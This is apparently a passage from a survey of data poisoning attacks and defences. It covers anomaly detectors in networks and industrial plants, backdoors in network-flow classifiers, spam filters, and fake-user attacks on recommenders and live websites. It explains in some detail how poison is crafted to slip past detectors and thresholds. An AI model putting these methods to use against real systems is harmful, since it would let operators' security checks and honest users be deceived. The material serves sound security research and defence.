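Antidote, the defence in the 2009 paper, replaces variance with the median absolute deviation, which is the median of the values' distances from their own median. For the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the variance is 2 and the median absolute deviation is 1. If an attacker changes the last value to 100, the variance rises to about 1,617, but the median absolute deviation is still 1. Antidote looks for the directions in which the median absolute deviation is largest, so a few bursts of chaff have little effect on them.

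Changing the directions also required changing the threshold. The original detector's threshold formula assumes that the remainders follow a normal distribution. With the robust directions, very large remainders were more common than a normal distribution predicts, and Nelson found that the old formula would have flagged too much ordinary traffic. Antidote therefore assumes a Laplace distribution, in which large values are more common.

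Without poisoning, the two detectors performed about equally well. With moderate amounts of chaff, the original detector did little better than random guessing. Antidote's performance fell only slightly when chaff added 10% to the traffic, and it protected nearly all the routes through the network. However, the attackers had designed their chaff to raise variance, and Antidote uses the median absolute deviation instead. The results are therefore weaker evidence of how Antidote would perform against an attacker who knows of the defence and designs chaff to change that measure.

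### Autoencoders in a water treatment plant

Detectors in industrial plants often monitor sensor readings, such as the water level in a tank. In *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021) attacked an autoencoder trained to reconstruct short sequences of readings from normal operation. The autoencoder reconstructs unfamiliar sequences less accurately, so the detector raises an alarm if the largest gap between any reading and its reconstruction stays above a threshold throughout a short window. The window prevents brief spikes from triggering alarms.

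The attacker controls one sensor and wants, for example, to report a full tank as nearly empty so that the pumps keep running and the tank overflows. The detector and the plant's controller receive the same false readings. Kravchik and colleagues assume the attacker knows everything about the detector, including when the operator retrains it. They justify this by noting that states often sponsor attacks on industrial systems.

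The attacker's two-level problem is to choose poison that minimises the retrained autoencoder's error on the planned false readings. The poison must not raise an alarm, and normal readings must not raise one after retraining, since false alarms would alert the operator.

Kravchik and colleagues solved this in two ways. In interpolation, the attacker starts from normal readings and tries a step towards the planned false ones. If the detector raises an alarm, the attacker takes a smaller step. Otherwise, the readings join the training data and the next step starts from there. Suppose the detector accepts any reading within 0.2 of the value it expects, and each retraining moves the expected value all the way to the latest poison. To make it accept a false reading 1 unit from normal, the attacker needs

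1 ÷ 0.2 − 1 = 4 batches of poison

because after four steps the detector expects 0.8 and accepts 1. With a threshold of 0.1, the attacker needs nine batches. Retraining on a mixture of old and new data moves the expected value less, so a real attack needs more.

The other method uses the gradient of the attacker's loss. Kravchik and colleagues judged the formula behind influence functions impractical for autoencoders, because they have too many parameters and their training usually stops before the loss is completely flat. They instead used back-gradient optimisation, which runs the training steps in reverse and adds up the poison's effect on each one. This is closely related to the unrolling that Tang and colleagues used on recommenders.

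On artificial signals made of linked sine waves, the back-gradient method hid larger attacks than interpolation did for every sequence length except the shortest. But it was often slow. In some tests the attacker used more than 100 batches of poisoned data, while the original training data amounted to only ten.

Kravchik and colleagues ran a more realistic test using records from a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore. They chose seven attacks that falsify a tank's water level. In the table, a batch is one stretch of false readings added to the training data.

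| Readings per sequence | Attacks hidden by interpolation | Batches needed | Attacks hidden by back-gradient | Batches needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 of 7 | 1–11 | 6 of 7 | 1 |
| 10 | 6 of 7 | 1–31 | 5 of 7 | 1–9 |
| 20 | 6 of 7 | 4–35 | 5 of 7 | 5–21 |
| 30 | 6 of 7 | 5–39 | 4 of 7 | 9–11 |

Interpolation hid more attacks than the more sophisticated method at every sequence length. Kravchik and colleagues suggest that interpolation's larger steps work better when sensors are loosely related, as they are in the plant, while small steps suit the closely linked artificial signals. With longer sequences, interpolation could not hide one attack, which lowers the reported water level by one millimetre a second.

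*Can't Boil This Frog* (2020), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, Kravchik and Shabtai, emphasised the robustness of these detectors in its title. The 2021 paper puts the attacks first, but still describes the detectors as having some inherent robustness, because most attacks required long sequences of poison. In that time, the plant's normal behaviour may change and make the poison useless, or an operator may notice the false readings.

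Stored records also leave out the plant's response. If a sensor falsely reports a low water level, the controller starts a pump, and other sensors then show the water arriving. A poisoned reading can therefore cause other readings that contradict it. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues examined this in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (2022), using a simulated chemical plant whose controls react to the false readings. To apply interpolation there, they had to develop a five-step procedure with two additional neural networks. They report that the simulation highlights how hard it is to poison a system that responds.

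### Lower thresholds, longer sequences and two detectors

The simplest defence suggested by the plant tests is a lower threshold, which forces the attacker to take smaller steps and to shift the readings the detector expects further before the intrusion passes. Kravchik and colleagues scaled each sensor's readings to a range of 1, so their usual threshold of 0.2 tolerated an error of a fifth of that range. At this threshold, the two attacks that change the water level gradually needed only one or two batches of poison. At 0.1, one of them was impossible to hide with sequences of ten or more readings.

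The table uses a threshold of 0.1 for three of the attacks and 0.2 for the other four. On the same plant data, Kravchik and colleagues found that the threshold could go as low as 0.05 without causing false alarms. Even the stricter setting in the table was therefore twice as high as it needed to be, and a well-tuned detector would probably have resisted more of the attacks. If the threshold is too low, however, ordinary changes in the plant raise alarms.

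Longer sequences also made most attacks harder, because the autoencoder checks each false reading against more of the surrounding readings. However, they slightly reduced the detector's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught. Kravchik and colleagues report a loss of 2–4%, but their scores fall from 0.846 for single readings to between 0.824 and 0.831 for sequences of 10 to 40, a loss of about 2–3%.

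The third defence runs two detectors side by side, one on short sequences and one on long ones. Either can raise the alarm, so the poison must get past both. The table shows how many batches interpolation needed on the artificial signals.

| Detector | Smaller attack (0.4) | Larger attack (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences of 2 readings | 5 | 8 |
| Sequences of 22 readings | 3 | 5 |
| Both together | 12 | 62 |

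Running both detectors delayed the attacker but did not stop either attack. On its own, the detector that used longer sequences was easier to poison than the other, so the benefit of longer sequences depends on the data and the attack. Kravchik and colleagues did not report results for the two-detector defence on the plant records or against the back-gradient method.

### Poisoning network-flow classifiers

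Some security systems learn from labelled examples of harmless and malicious traffic. *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (Severi, Boboila and colleagues, 2023) studied backdoors in these systems. A backdoor is a pattern that the classifier learns to associate with one label, here "harmless", so that it later lets through malicious traffic containing the pattern. The attacker cannot change labels and can only add network connections to traffic that the operator will label harmless. To do this, the attacker must control software on a machine that produces such traffic.

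The classifier uses summaries of 30 seconds of traffic, such as the number of connections of each type and the total number of bytes, rather than individual connections. The attacker therefore works out which summary figures matter most to the classifier and chooses high values for eight of them, because added connections can only raise a count. The attacker then looks for a run of real connections that produces values close to these and repeats that run in the harmless traffic.

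Severi and colleagues tested the attack on recorded traffic from a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. They added the pattern to malicious examples that a clean classifier had caught, then measured how many a poisoned classifier labeled harmless. Poisoning 0.1% of the training examples let up to 70% get past a classifier built from decision trees, and poisoning 1% raised that to 95%. A neural network was generally more resistant. On ordinary traffic, the F1 score changed by less than 0.037 on average, so the operator would see little sign of the attack in overall accuracy.

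Attackers could find the important figures without querying the classifier, by training a decision tree on their own small sample. On average, the tree identified these figures at least as well as a method that needs many queries. Choosing figures at random gave inconsistent and generally worse results. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (2024) addresses defence against this kind of backdoor.

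None of these attacks uses influence functions to select poisoned data. The backbone attackers with limited knowledge followed simple rules, and Severi and colleagues measured the importance of features, whereas influence functions measure the effect of individual data points. In *Robustness of Deep Autoencoder in Intrusion Detection under Adversarial Contamination*, Madani and Vlajic (2018) gradually added existing malicious samples to the data an autoencoder treats as normal, which requires no gradients. Influence estimates hold only near one trained model. This makes them less useful to an attacker who has to plan a long series of batches, each aimed at a different detector, and who can test whether the next batch raises an alarm.

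### Shared training and drift detectors

Many devices can also train an intrusion detector jointly. As in federated recommenders, an attacker who controls one device can falsify its updates directly. The server does not receive the traffic behind an update, so it cannot check whether that traffic was normal. The security company F-Secure (2020) studied ways to limit such attacks on detectors that fit a statistical distribution to their data and apply a threshold.

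Malware classifiers often have a second model that detects drift, which occurs when new programs begin to differ from those the classifier was trained on. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) note that earlier research on evasion and poisoning concentrated on the classifiers, and that it was unclear how the same attacks would affect a classifier and a drift detector working together. The two models have different purposes and techniques, so poison that works on one may not work on the other. Yang, Lie and Papernot therefore study attacks on the drift detector as well as on the pair.

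### Poisoning that causes false alarms

An attacker can also make a detector useless by causing so many false alarms that the operator ignores it or switches it off. On the Abilene data, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would mean about two false alarms a week, while 5% would mean about 100. This attack doesn't require choosing an intrusion in advance or keeping the detector's behaviour looking normal, but the operator will soon notice that something is wrong.

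Poison meant to hide an intrusion can cause false alarms by accident. If the attacker in the two-link example stops sending chaff, the detector is still fitted to traffic in which link B carries 10 more units on average and swings twice as far as link A. At the busiest time, ordinary traffic then lies 8.9 units from the main direction, above the threshold of 6. To avoid this, Kravchik and colleagues required normal readings to pass after retraining. When their poison caused false alarms, they added clean data until the alarms stopped.

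Nelson deliberately caused false alarms in SpamBayes, a spam filter that learns from its users' email. The attacker sends messages containing many ordinary words. Once users mark these messages as spam, the filter treats the words as signs of spam and starts to reject legitimate email. When the attacker controlled 1% of the training messages, the strongest version of the attack made the filter misclassify more than 95% of legitimate messages, counting those it marked "unsure". A more realistic version, based on words from Usenet discussion forums, affected 19%.

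As a defence, Nelson trained small test filters with and without each new message, and rejected any message that made them much less accurate. This directly measures the kind of effect that influence functions estimate, but it requires training several filters for every message. The defence caught all the messages stuffed with ordinary words. It also rejected about 3% of non-attack messages, and the share of legitimate email classified correctly fell from about 98% to 95%.

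The defence was much weaker against an attacker who wanted the filter to block one particular email, such as a competitor's bid. This attacker sends messages containing words the email is likely to use. Even when the attacker guessed all the words, the defence removed only 25% of the poison, and the filter sent 66% of the targeted emails to the spam folder, compared with 86% without the defence. Nelson attributes this weakness to the poison affecting one future message, which may have little in common with the messages used for testing.

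## Tests of defences for recommenders

An operator who suspects an attack can remove the fake users, give doubtful data less weight, or train the recommender to be harder to manipulate. Researchers test these defences on the same kind of stored datasets used to test attacks, and compare the target item's hit ratio with and without the defence. They should also check how many real users the defence removes, how much it reduces accuracy, and whether it still works when the attacker knows about it, but many tests leave out at least one of these checks.

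Cheng and colleagues point out that most datasets have no labels showing which users are fake. Researchers usually treat all the original users as real and only the accounts they added as fake. If a dataset already contains paid reviewers, a detector that flags them is scored as making errors. The added accounts may also differ from those real attackers create.

### What gives a fake user away

Many detectors reduce each user's ratings to a few summary figures, called features, and look for unusual values. Fang and colleagues used six. One of them, RDMA (rating deviation from mean agreement), is

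RDMA = (1 ÷ number of items the user rated) × Σ (|user's rating − item's average| ÷ item's number of ratings)

Dividing by the item's number of ratings gives the most weight to disagreements about rarely rated items, which attackers often promote. Another feature, MeanVar, excludes the items to which the user gave their top rating, since these may be the attack's targets. It then averages the squared difference between the user's rating of each remaining item and that item's average rating. Accounts that rate fillers at random tend to have a high MeanVar. TMF (target model focus) is high when many other users gave their top ratings to the same items as the user did.

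RDMA can miss a large attack because the fake ratings shift the average towards themselves. Suppose an item has 20 honest ratings with an average of 3.2. A single fake user who rates it 5 is 1.7 points above the new average. With 58 such users, the average rises to 4.54, and each of them is less than half a point away from it. An honest user who gave the item a 3 is now 1.5 points away and looks more suspicious than the fakes. TMF doesn't have this weakness, since it rises as more accounts promote the same item, but it can also be high for fans of a genuinely popular item.

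### A detector trained on the attack

Fang and colleagues trained a support vector machine on the six features, using 800 fake users and 800 real ones. They trained a separate detector for each attack, removed every user it flagged and measured the hit ratio again. The table shows HR@10 for the S-attack, the version that uses influential users.

| Fake users | Yelp, no detector | Yelp, with detector | Reduction | Music, no detector | Music, with detector | Reduction |
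|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 6.4% | 2.4% | 62% | 5.4% | 2.0% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 22.6% | 4.7% | 79% | 15.2% | 3.4% | 78% |
| 1% | 44.2% | 18.3% | 59% | 25.7% | 12.2% | 53% |
| 3% | 54.3% | 39.7% | 27% | 41.7% | 29.9% | 28% |
| 5% | 68.1% | 45.0% | 34% | 60.2% | 37.0% | 38% |

On Yelp, the detector cut the hit ratio from 0.2262 to 0.0474 when fake users were 0.5% of real ones, but only from 0.5429 to 0.3968 at 3%. It may still have caught at least as large a share of the fakes at 3%. The surviving accounts had less effect than an undefended attack with 1% fake users, so the detector could have removed two thirds of the fakes and still left enough to reach about 40% of lists. An attacker can therefore make up for the detector by creating more accounts, and would need between 1% and 3% fake users, instead of 0.5%, to get back to a hit ratio of about 0.23.

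Disguise mattered more than optimisation in the small attacks. At an attack size of 0.5% on Yelp, the S-attack got its target into 1.4 times as many recommendation lists as the older gradient attack by Li and colleagues when there was no detector, and nearly eight times as many after detection. The S-attack's filler ratings imitate each item's real ones, so MeanVar is little help in detecting the attack.

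The test favours the defender, who had 800 labelled examples of the same attack, more than the roughly 577 fake users in the largest attack on Yelp. A real operator would have to recognise an attack before collecting examples of it. The attacker made the fake users look ordinary in general but did not design them to evade these six features.

Fang and colleagues say the detector also removed a small number of normal users, but they don't give a figure. When there was no attack, filtering lowered the target items' average hit ratio on Yelp from 0.15% to 0.10%. Losing normal users might explain the drop, but it is only about six recommendation lists per item.

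### Real users flagged by mistake

Even a low false-positive rate matters because real users greatly outnumber fakes. Suppose a service has 10,000 real users and 50 fake ones, an attack size of 0.5%. A detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 2% of real users will flag 45 fakes and 200 real users, or about four real users for each fake. With 500 fakes, the same detector would flag 450 fakes and 200 real users. An operator who doesn't know how many fakes there are can't tell whether most of the flagged users are real or fake.

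In their RecAD benchmark, Wang and colleagues report results for real and fake users separately, so their figures can be converted to a more realistic attack size. The table shows six detectors tested against AIA, the attack by Tang and colleagues. The last column is calculated for an attack size of 0.5%.

| Detector | Labelled fakes for training | Fakes caught | Real users flagged | Real users flagged per fake caught |
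|---|---|---|---|---|
| DegreeSAD | Yes | 63.0% | 15.5% | 49 |
| CoDetector | Yes | 84.6% | 13.9% | 33 |
| BayesDetector | Yes | 91.0% | 5.4% | 12 |
| SemiSAD | A few | 0% | 0% | – |
| PCASelectUser | No | 3.4% | 1.5% | 88 |
| FAP | No | 18.4% | 0.8% | 9 |

In the original results, 91.5% of the users BayesDetector flagged as fake were fake. That was possible only because about two in five of the test users were fake. At an attack size of 0.5%, about 8% of flagged users would be fake. SemiSAD classified every user as real and still got an F1 score of 0.945 on real users.

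The detectors trained on labelled fakes did about equally well against all five attacks in the benchmark, while those without labels were much less consistent. PCASelectUser, which looks for users whose ratings vary together, caught none of the fake accounts from the random and segment attacks. FAP caught about a third of the fake accounts made by two learned attacks, Leg-UP and WGAN, without flagging any real users.

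More recent work focuses on well-hidden fake profiles, which imitate ordinary users and come in small numbers. *Is there a bottom line for poisoning?* (2026) introduces a detector called STOP, which screens out users with only weak links to possible attackers, then looks for unusual patterns among the rest. The paper reports average improvements over existing methods of 12.34% in the detection rate and 2.75% in the false alarm rate. If these are percentage points, the second improvement may matter more, because in the example with 10,000 real users and 50 fakes, STOP would catch six more fakes and wrongly flag 275 fewer real users. STOP also found accounts in real data that showed suspicious signs, such as extreme ratings and contradictory review styles, but the data has no labels, so it is unknown how many of them were fake.

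### Influence estimates as a detector

The influence functions that help an attacker choose false data can also help a defender find it. For a suspicious item, the operator can estimate how its predicted rating would change if each user were removed in turn, then investigate the users with the largest effect. This doesn't require examples of earlier attacks. It works well against a lone fake user but poorly against a group. The table shows this through the change in predicted rating for the earlier example, where an item has four honest ratings of 2 and each fake user rates it 5.

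| Fake users | Estimate, removing one fake | Estimate, removing one honest user | Estimate, removing all fakes | Actual change, removing all fakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.47 | +0.03 | −0.47 | −0.57 |
| 4 | −0.21 | +0.12 | −0.84 | −1.51 |
| 10 | −0.08 | +0.12 | −0.76 | −2.27 |

A single fake user is obvious, but when there are ten, each seems to matter less than each honest user, because the other nine keep the prediction high when one is removed. An operator who ranked users by the size of their effect, as Fang and colleagues did when they chose influential users, would investigate the honest users first. A more accurate influence estimate would not help, because exact retraining without one user at a time gives the same ranking. The operator has to test groups of users, and the number of possible groups is enormous.

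The signs of the estimates still separate the users who raise the prediction from those who lower it, but they cannot show which group is honest. The estimates would be the same if the item were good and the four users who rated it 2 worked for a competitor.

### Giving suspicious data less weight

An operator who is unsure about an account can reduce its influence without removing it. With four fake users in the example, the item's predicted rating is 3.11. Giving each of them a weight of 0.2 lowers it to 2.07, while removing them would lower it to 1.6. Reducing an honest user's weight by mistake also does less harm than removing that user. If one honest user is also given a weight of 0.2, the prediction rises only to 2.08.

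Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust-GRS*, use this idea for graph neural networks. They trained LightGCN on data from the review site Douban with each of nine attacks. In every case, the model learned the fake data faster than the real data in the early rounds, as measured by training loss. They suspect this is because fake users are few and closely resemble one another.

The first defence deleted the data with the lowest loss after five rounds. When it deleted 1% of the data, 98% of what it removed was fake, but when it deleted 10%, only 65% was. The target items still appeared in recommendations, and deleting more data reduced the recommender's accuracy by as much as 41%.

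Trust-GRS starts with the 0.5% of data with the lowest loss, which should consist almost entirely of fake users, and looks for items that many of them share. An algorithm based on PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, gives each of these items a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be a target. A user's score is the average over the items they chose, so the method can also identify fakes outside the original 0.5%. It then gives likely fakes less weight in the graph network's message passing. It treats items whose score exceeds a threshold as certain targets and gives them no weight.

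Mu and colleagues tested the method against 12 attacks on three datasets, with 5% fake users and five unpopular target items. It reduced HR@50 to zero in every test. On LightGCN, however, the attacks usually had little effect even without the defence, putting the target on fewer than 0.3% of lists in 31 of the 36 tests.

The results are more impressive on recommenders that use contrastive learning. These models train on altered copies of the graph. They learn to recognise the same user or item in different copies and to keep different ones apart. Without a defence, the two attacks tested reached between 1.8% and 9.5% of lists, and Trust-GRS again reduced this to zero. AntiFU, an earlier defence built for graph recommenders, had almost no effect in several of the same tests.

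Trust-GRS stopped all the attacks at a threshold of 0.6, the setting in the main tests. Without a threshold, three of them still had some effect on MovieLens-1M. At lower thresholds, Trust-GRS misclassifies more real data, and under the strongest attack the recommender lost up to 31% of its accuracy. Mu and colleagues report little loss on clean data.

Suppressing suspected targets also gives attackers a new opportunity. A seller could use crude fake accounts to promote a competitor's product, so that the defence treats the product as a target and stops recommending it. The tests could not reveal this danger because the target items were not recommended to anyone before the attack.

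### Training a model to tolerate poison

Adversarial training does not try to identify fake users. In its usual form for recommenders, it minimises

*L*(θ) + λ*L*(θ + Δ)

where θ contains the user and item vectors, *L* is the ordinary training loss and λ sets the weight of the second term. Δ is the change to the vectors that raises the loss most, up to a fixed size. The model has to give good recommendations even when its vectors are slightly wrong, so it should depend less on the fine details that link a fake user to real ones.

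Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Shortest Plank*, argue that adversarial training shouldn't change every user's vector by the same amount, because most attacks affect only a minority of users. Large changes can worsen recommendations for the rest, and small ones protect too little. The researchers found that attacks were more likely to affect users with a low training loss, whose choices the model had learned well. Their method, vulnerability-aware adversarial training (VAT), is meant to make larger changes to those users' vectors. The formula printed in the paper probably contains a misprint, because it does the reverse. It multiplies the size of the change by 0.12 for a user whose loss is half the average and by 0.88 for one whose loss is one and a half times the average.

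This finding complicates detection by training loss. Such a detector is most likely to mistakenly remove the real users with the lowest loss, and these may be the users the recommender serves best.

Zhang and colleagues added 1% fake users to promote five items that had not been on any user's recommendation list. The table shows the targets' average HR@50 on LightGCN, using Yelp data with 31,668 users. DP is an attack designed for deep recommenders, and Rev is the attack by Tang and colleagues.

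| Defence | Random attack | Bandwagon attack | DP | Rev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38% | 1.29% | 0.45% | 1.76% |
| Removing unlikely user–item links | 0.06% | 1.61% | 3.94% | 5.97% |
| GraphRfi, a trained detector | 0.43% | 0.96% | 0.58% | 1.60% |
| Uniform adversarial training | 0.29% | 1.05% | 0.37% | 1.14% |
| VAT | 0.08% | 0.69% | 0.37% | 0.93% |

VAT roughly halved the effect of the strongest attack, from about 560 users per target to about 290. Removing links between users and items with dissimilar vectors worked best against random profiles but made Rev more than three times as effective, possibly because Rev's fake users fit the model well, so the filter removes real links and keeps the false ones. GraphRfi was trained on examples of the random attack, but that attack was slightly more effective with GraphRfi than without it.

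Uniform adversarial training is less reliable than it appears from this table. With matrix factorisation on Gowalla data, it made three of the four attacks more effective, while VAT weakened all four.

VAT removes no users, and it improved accuracy when there was no attack. With matrix factorisation, it raised the share of held-out choices in the recommender's top 20 from 11.4% to 13.4% on Gowalla and from 3.8% to 4.1% on Yelp, while GraphRfi lowered it to 10.4% and 3.7%. Zhang and colleagues explain that changing the vectors also counteracts overfitting, so an operator might want VAT even without an attack.

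Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training*, add data instead. They train three recommenders, and whenever two of them predict the same rating after rounding, that rating is added to the third one's training data. The extra ratings are meant to dilute the false ones, and no real data is lost. The method outperformed two forms of adversarial training in their tests. But all three models start from the same poisoned data, so they can agree on a wrong rating. With four fake users in the one-item example, the models would agree on a rating of 3 instead of 2, and the extra data would reinforce the attack.

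*Fight Fire with Fire* (2021), cited in the survey by Wang and colleagues, uses poisoning as a defence. The operator adds its own fake users, chosen to reduce the model's training error and so make the model harder for an attacker to mislead.

### Attackers who know the defence

Most of these tests used attacks designed for an undefended recommender. The developers of cooperative training, however, also built GCoAttack, an attack that trains against their own defence. In each round, the three recommenders add their agreed ratings, and the attack then adjusts its fake profiles to the strengthened models. They report that GCoAttack did more harm than the same attack designed without the defence, so tests with ordinary attacks probably overestimate how well a defence works.

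Zhang and colleagues tested VAT against a version of DP adapted to the defence, and report that VAT did better against it than against ordinary DP. They take this as a sign of VAT's strength, but it is better evidence of a weakness in the adapted attack. An attacker who knows about VAT can still use ordinary DP, so a well-designed adaptive attack should never do worse than that. They did not adapt Rev, the strongest attack on LightGCN, because they considered it too closely tied to the recommender's loss function.

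Trust-GRS has an obvious weakness in that it depends on the model learning fake data unusually fast. An informed attacker could add a penalty for low early loss when generating the profiles, or spread the accounts over many targets so that no item stands out. Mu and colleagues themselves propose developing attacks that hide the difference between real and fake data. Leg-UP and RAGAN already train their profiles against a detector, though not against Trust-GRS.

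PORE's certificates hold even against an attacker who knows the defence, but only for a small number of fake accounts. None of the other defences here has such a guarantee, so the evidence for each depends on the strength of the attacks its developers tried.

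## Live experiments and observed manipulation of deployed systems

Most of the attacks and defences described so far were tested on stored data. On a live service, an attacker also has to get past filters for false activity, usually without knowing the model, while real users keep adding data. A few researchers have tested attacks on working websites, and others have studied fake reviews that sellers bought. X publishes the scoring code and ratings of its fact-checking system, which lets researchers simulate attacks on a deployed system in unusual detail.

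### False links between items on five websites

Many sites show a list headed "People who viewed this also viewed". To build it, the site counts how often people visit two items in the same session. Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, give the usual score as

similarity of two items = joint visits ÷ *f*(visits to the first, visits to the second)

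In YouTube's published method, *f* is the product of the two visit counts, and in Amazon's it is the square root of that product. Under both, an unpopular item needs fewer joint visits than a popular one to get the same score. Suppose a video has 1,000 views, and the last item on its list has 5,000 views and 40 joint visits with it. Another video with 200 views and no joint visits would overtake that item after 2 false joint visits under YouTube's formula, or 9 under Amazon's. YouTube kept videos with very few views off these lists, which excluded the items that would have been easiest to promote.

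An attacker with a limited number of false visits must choose which items to link to the target and how many visits to use on each. Yang, Gong and Cai wrote this choice as a linear optimisation problem that maximises the number of people who would see the target. In their simulations, the solution worked better than linking the target to the most popular items or to random ones.

They then tested the attack for three weeks on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. On each site they chose 40 targets at random and tried to promote half and demote the rest. The average promoted YouTube video ended up on the recommendation lists of more than 200 other videos, over half of those the attack had aimed at. Those other videos had more than 600,000 all-time views combined, but far fewer people would have watched them during the experiment and seen the promoted video beside them.

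The effects on the other sites were smaller. A promoted restaurant on Yelp appeared in the recommendation lists of just over 20 others, and a promoted LinkedIn profile gained about 15 appearances. A smaller share of attempts succeeded on eBay than on YouTube. Yang, Gong and Cai attribute this to eBay hiding each item's view count, which forces the attacker to guess. That is plausible, but eBay also gave much more weight to visits from registered users. In a simulation, showing view counts only in ranges of 2,000 reduced the attack's effect by about 40%.

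The Amazon results cover only items that rarely sold. Once an item had sold more than a few times, Amazon replaced its list with one based on purchases, and the researchers dropped such items from their figures. The demotion results are less certain than the promotion results on every site, because an attempt counted as a success when the target disappeared from a list, which can happen without any attack.

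Real visitors saw the altered lists. Yang, Gong and Cai wrote that they knew of no way to get such results without affecting the live systems. They kept the tests small and reported the weakness to the companies. To test YouTube's personal recommendations, they attacked only 25 accounts, all of which they had created. They said it was unclear whether their attack would work on a new YouTube recommender, based on deep learning, that Google had recently described.

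### Changing one person's history

In *Take This Personally*, Xing, Meng and colleagues (2013) attacked the records of individual users. When a user opened a web page that the attacker controlled, the page made their browser send requests to YouTube, Google or Amazon in their name. The service recorded these as the user's own views or searches and personalised its results accordingly. This attack is closer to evasion than to poisoning, since it mainly changes what the service shows that one user. But if it reached enough people, the false records could also affect a model trained on everyone's history.

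On new YouTube accounts, the attack successfully promoted all 100 popular channels the researchers tried. The promoted videos filled both personalised places beside each of 114 test videos. Established accounts were harder to influence. Of 22 volunteers with long viewing histories, 14 saw a promoted video beside each of the three videos they chose to watch. Longer histories generally gave more protection, but one account with almost 3,500 earlier views still showed a promoted video nearly 80% of the time.

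Google personalized search results using both a person's last few searches and their longer history, so Xing and colleagues tested an attack on each. They counted an attack as successful if it raised a page already in the first ten results or moved a lower-ranked page into the first ten.

| Attack | Pages ranked 2nd to 10th | Pages ranked 11th to 30th |
|---|---|---|
| On recent searches | 371 of 846 (44%) | 358 of 1,290 (28%) |
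| On longer history | 851 of 4,959 (17%) | 80 of 11,020 (0.7%) |

The first attack wore off after ten minutes or four searches, whichever came sooner. The second counted as a success only if it survived 20 unrelated searches, and most of the successes the researchers tracked further survived 60. But they tried 25 sets of search terms for each page and kept the best, so an attacker with only one attempt would do worse than the table shows. On ten volunteers' accounts, 97% of the successful attacks on recent searches still worked, compared with 78% of those on longer history.

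On Amazon, the attack got about 78% of bestselling products onto the victim's home page, but only 5% of gift cards. It was less effective for products chosen at random, which had fewer links to other products. These recommendations depended on the most recent searches and views stored in the browser, so a little ordinary browsing would probably have replaced the false entries.

Xing and colleagues ran most of their tests on new accounts. In tests with volunteers, they promoted only one YouTube channel to limit the inconvenience. They describe their attacks as fragile. A service could block them by requiring every request to carry a code it had issued, but it would then also lose the genuine activity it collects through other websites. These results reflect the sites as they were in 2013, or in 2017 for false joint visits. They are good evidence that large companies had deployed recommenders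 without protecting them against simple attacks, but do not establish that the same weaknesses still exist.

### What real fake reviews did to recommendations

Researchers studying real fraud have to work out afterwards which accounts are false. In *Who is Really Affected by Fraudulent Reviews?*, Shrestha, Spezzano and Pera (2018) counted Yelp users as spammers if they had at least one review in the site's list of suspected fakes. On Amazon, they counted anyone who had given a product 4 or 5 stars in a review that most voters found unhelpful. They trained matrix factorisation with and without these users' reviews and compared the predictions for everyone else.

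| Dataset | Ratings per user | Suspected spammers | Average shift in predicted ratings | Other users with worse recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, beauty | 1.5 | 3.3% | 0.12 | 0.7% |
| Amazon, health | 1.4 | 4.1% | 0.05 | 5.6% |
| Yelp, hotels | 1.2 | 14.9% | 0.15 | 4.0% |
| Yelp, restaurants | 1.9 | 20.3% | 0.13 | 26.6% |

Earlier simulations had produced shifts several times larger than those Shrestha and colleagues found, between 0.5 and 1.5 points. They argue that the shifts they found are too small to promote or demote a product. Removing the spammers also had little effect on the overall prediction error, changing it by at most 0.03. For beauty products the error rose, perhaps because the model had less data to learn from.

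However, the comparison with simulations is not quite fair. A simulated attack concentrates its fake users on one or a few targets, and researchers often measure the shift on those targets alone. Real spammers work for many businesses, so an average over their effects can hide a large change for one hotel. The data were also extremely sparse. With fewer than two ratings per user, matrix factorisation can learn very little about anyone's tastes, and fake users have few real ones to resemble. The restaurant data, which had the most ratings per user and the most spammers, also had the largest share of other users who got worse recommendations.

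Removing the spammers most benefited users who nearly always agreed with the majority about a product and users who often disagreed with it. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that careless spammers, who rate products very differently from the majority, mislead the first group, while spammers who mostly agree with the majority mislead the second. The spammers' ratings matched the majority view about as often as other users' ratings did, so a detector that looks for unusual opinions would miss many spammers and flag honest users.

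The labels are also uncertain. An unhelpful five-star review may be sincere, and one suspicious review does not make all of a person's other reviews false. Spammers that Yelp's filter missed count as honest users and stay in both versions of the data, which would make the measured effect too small. The best-disguised fakes are the most likely to escape the filter, so a dataset of detected fraud tends to overrepresent clumsy attempts.

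### What fake reviews did to sales

Buying reviews can be profitable even if it does not affect the recommender. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022) tracked the Amazon ratings, reviews, sales ranks, prices and advertising of products whose sellers bought reviews through large private groups on Facebook and other sites. The researchers collected the data on these purchases by hand.

After sellers bought fake reviews, their products' average ratings and numbers of reviews rose briefly. Amazon deleted about half of the products' reviews, but on average more than 100 days after they appeared, which gave sellers plenty of time to profit from them. *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio's overview of their own research, reports that some sellers bought reviews for products that already had many reviews and high ratings. Attackers therefore do not always choose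 the obscure items that are easiest to promote in simulations.

Sales might rise after a seller buys reviews because the seller also cut the price or bought advertising. To separate these causes, the researchers used a sudden but temporary change in Amazon's policy that, for reasons unrelated to any one product, altered how much sellers could manipulate their ratings. They concluded that manipulating ratings has a large causal effect on sales.

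This is the strongest evidence here that fake reviews work, but it does not measure how much they poison a recommender. A higher rating may persuade shoppers to buy a product even if the site's recommendations stay the same. It may also move the product up the search results, and each extra sale gives the recommender a genuine record of somebody choosing it. Outside researchers see only the combined effect. To separate these effects, Amazon would have to retrain its recommender without the fake reviews and compare the results. Companies seldom publish the models and data that anyone else would need to do this.

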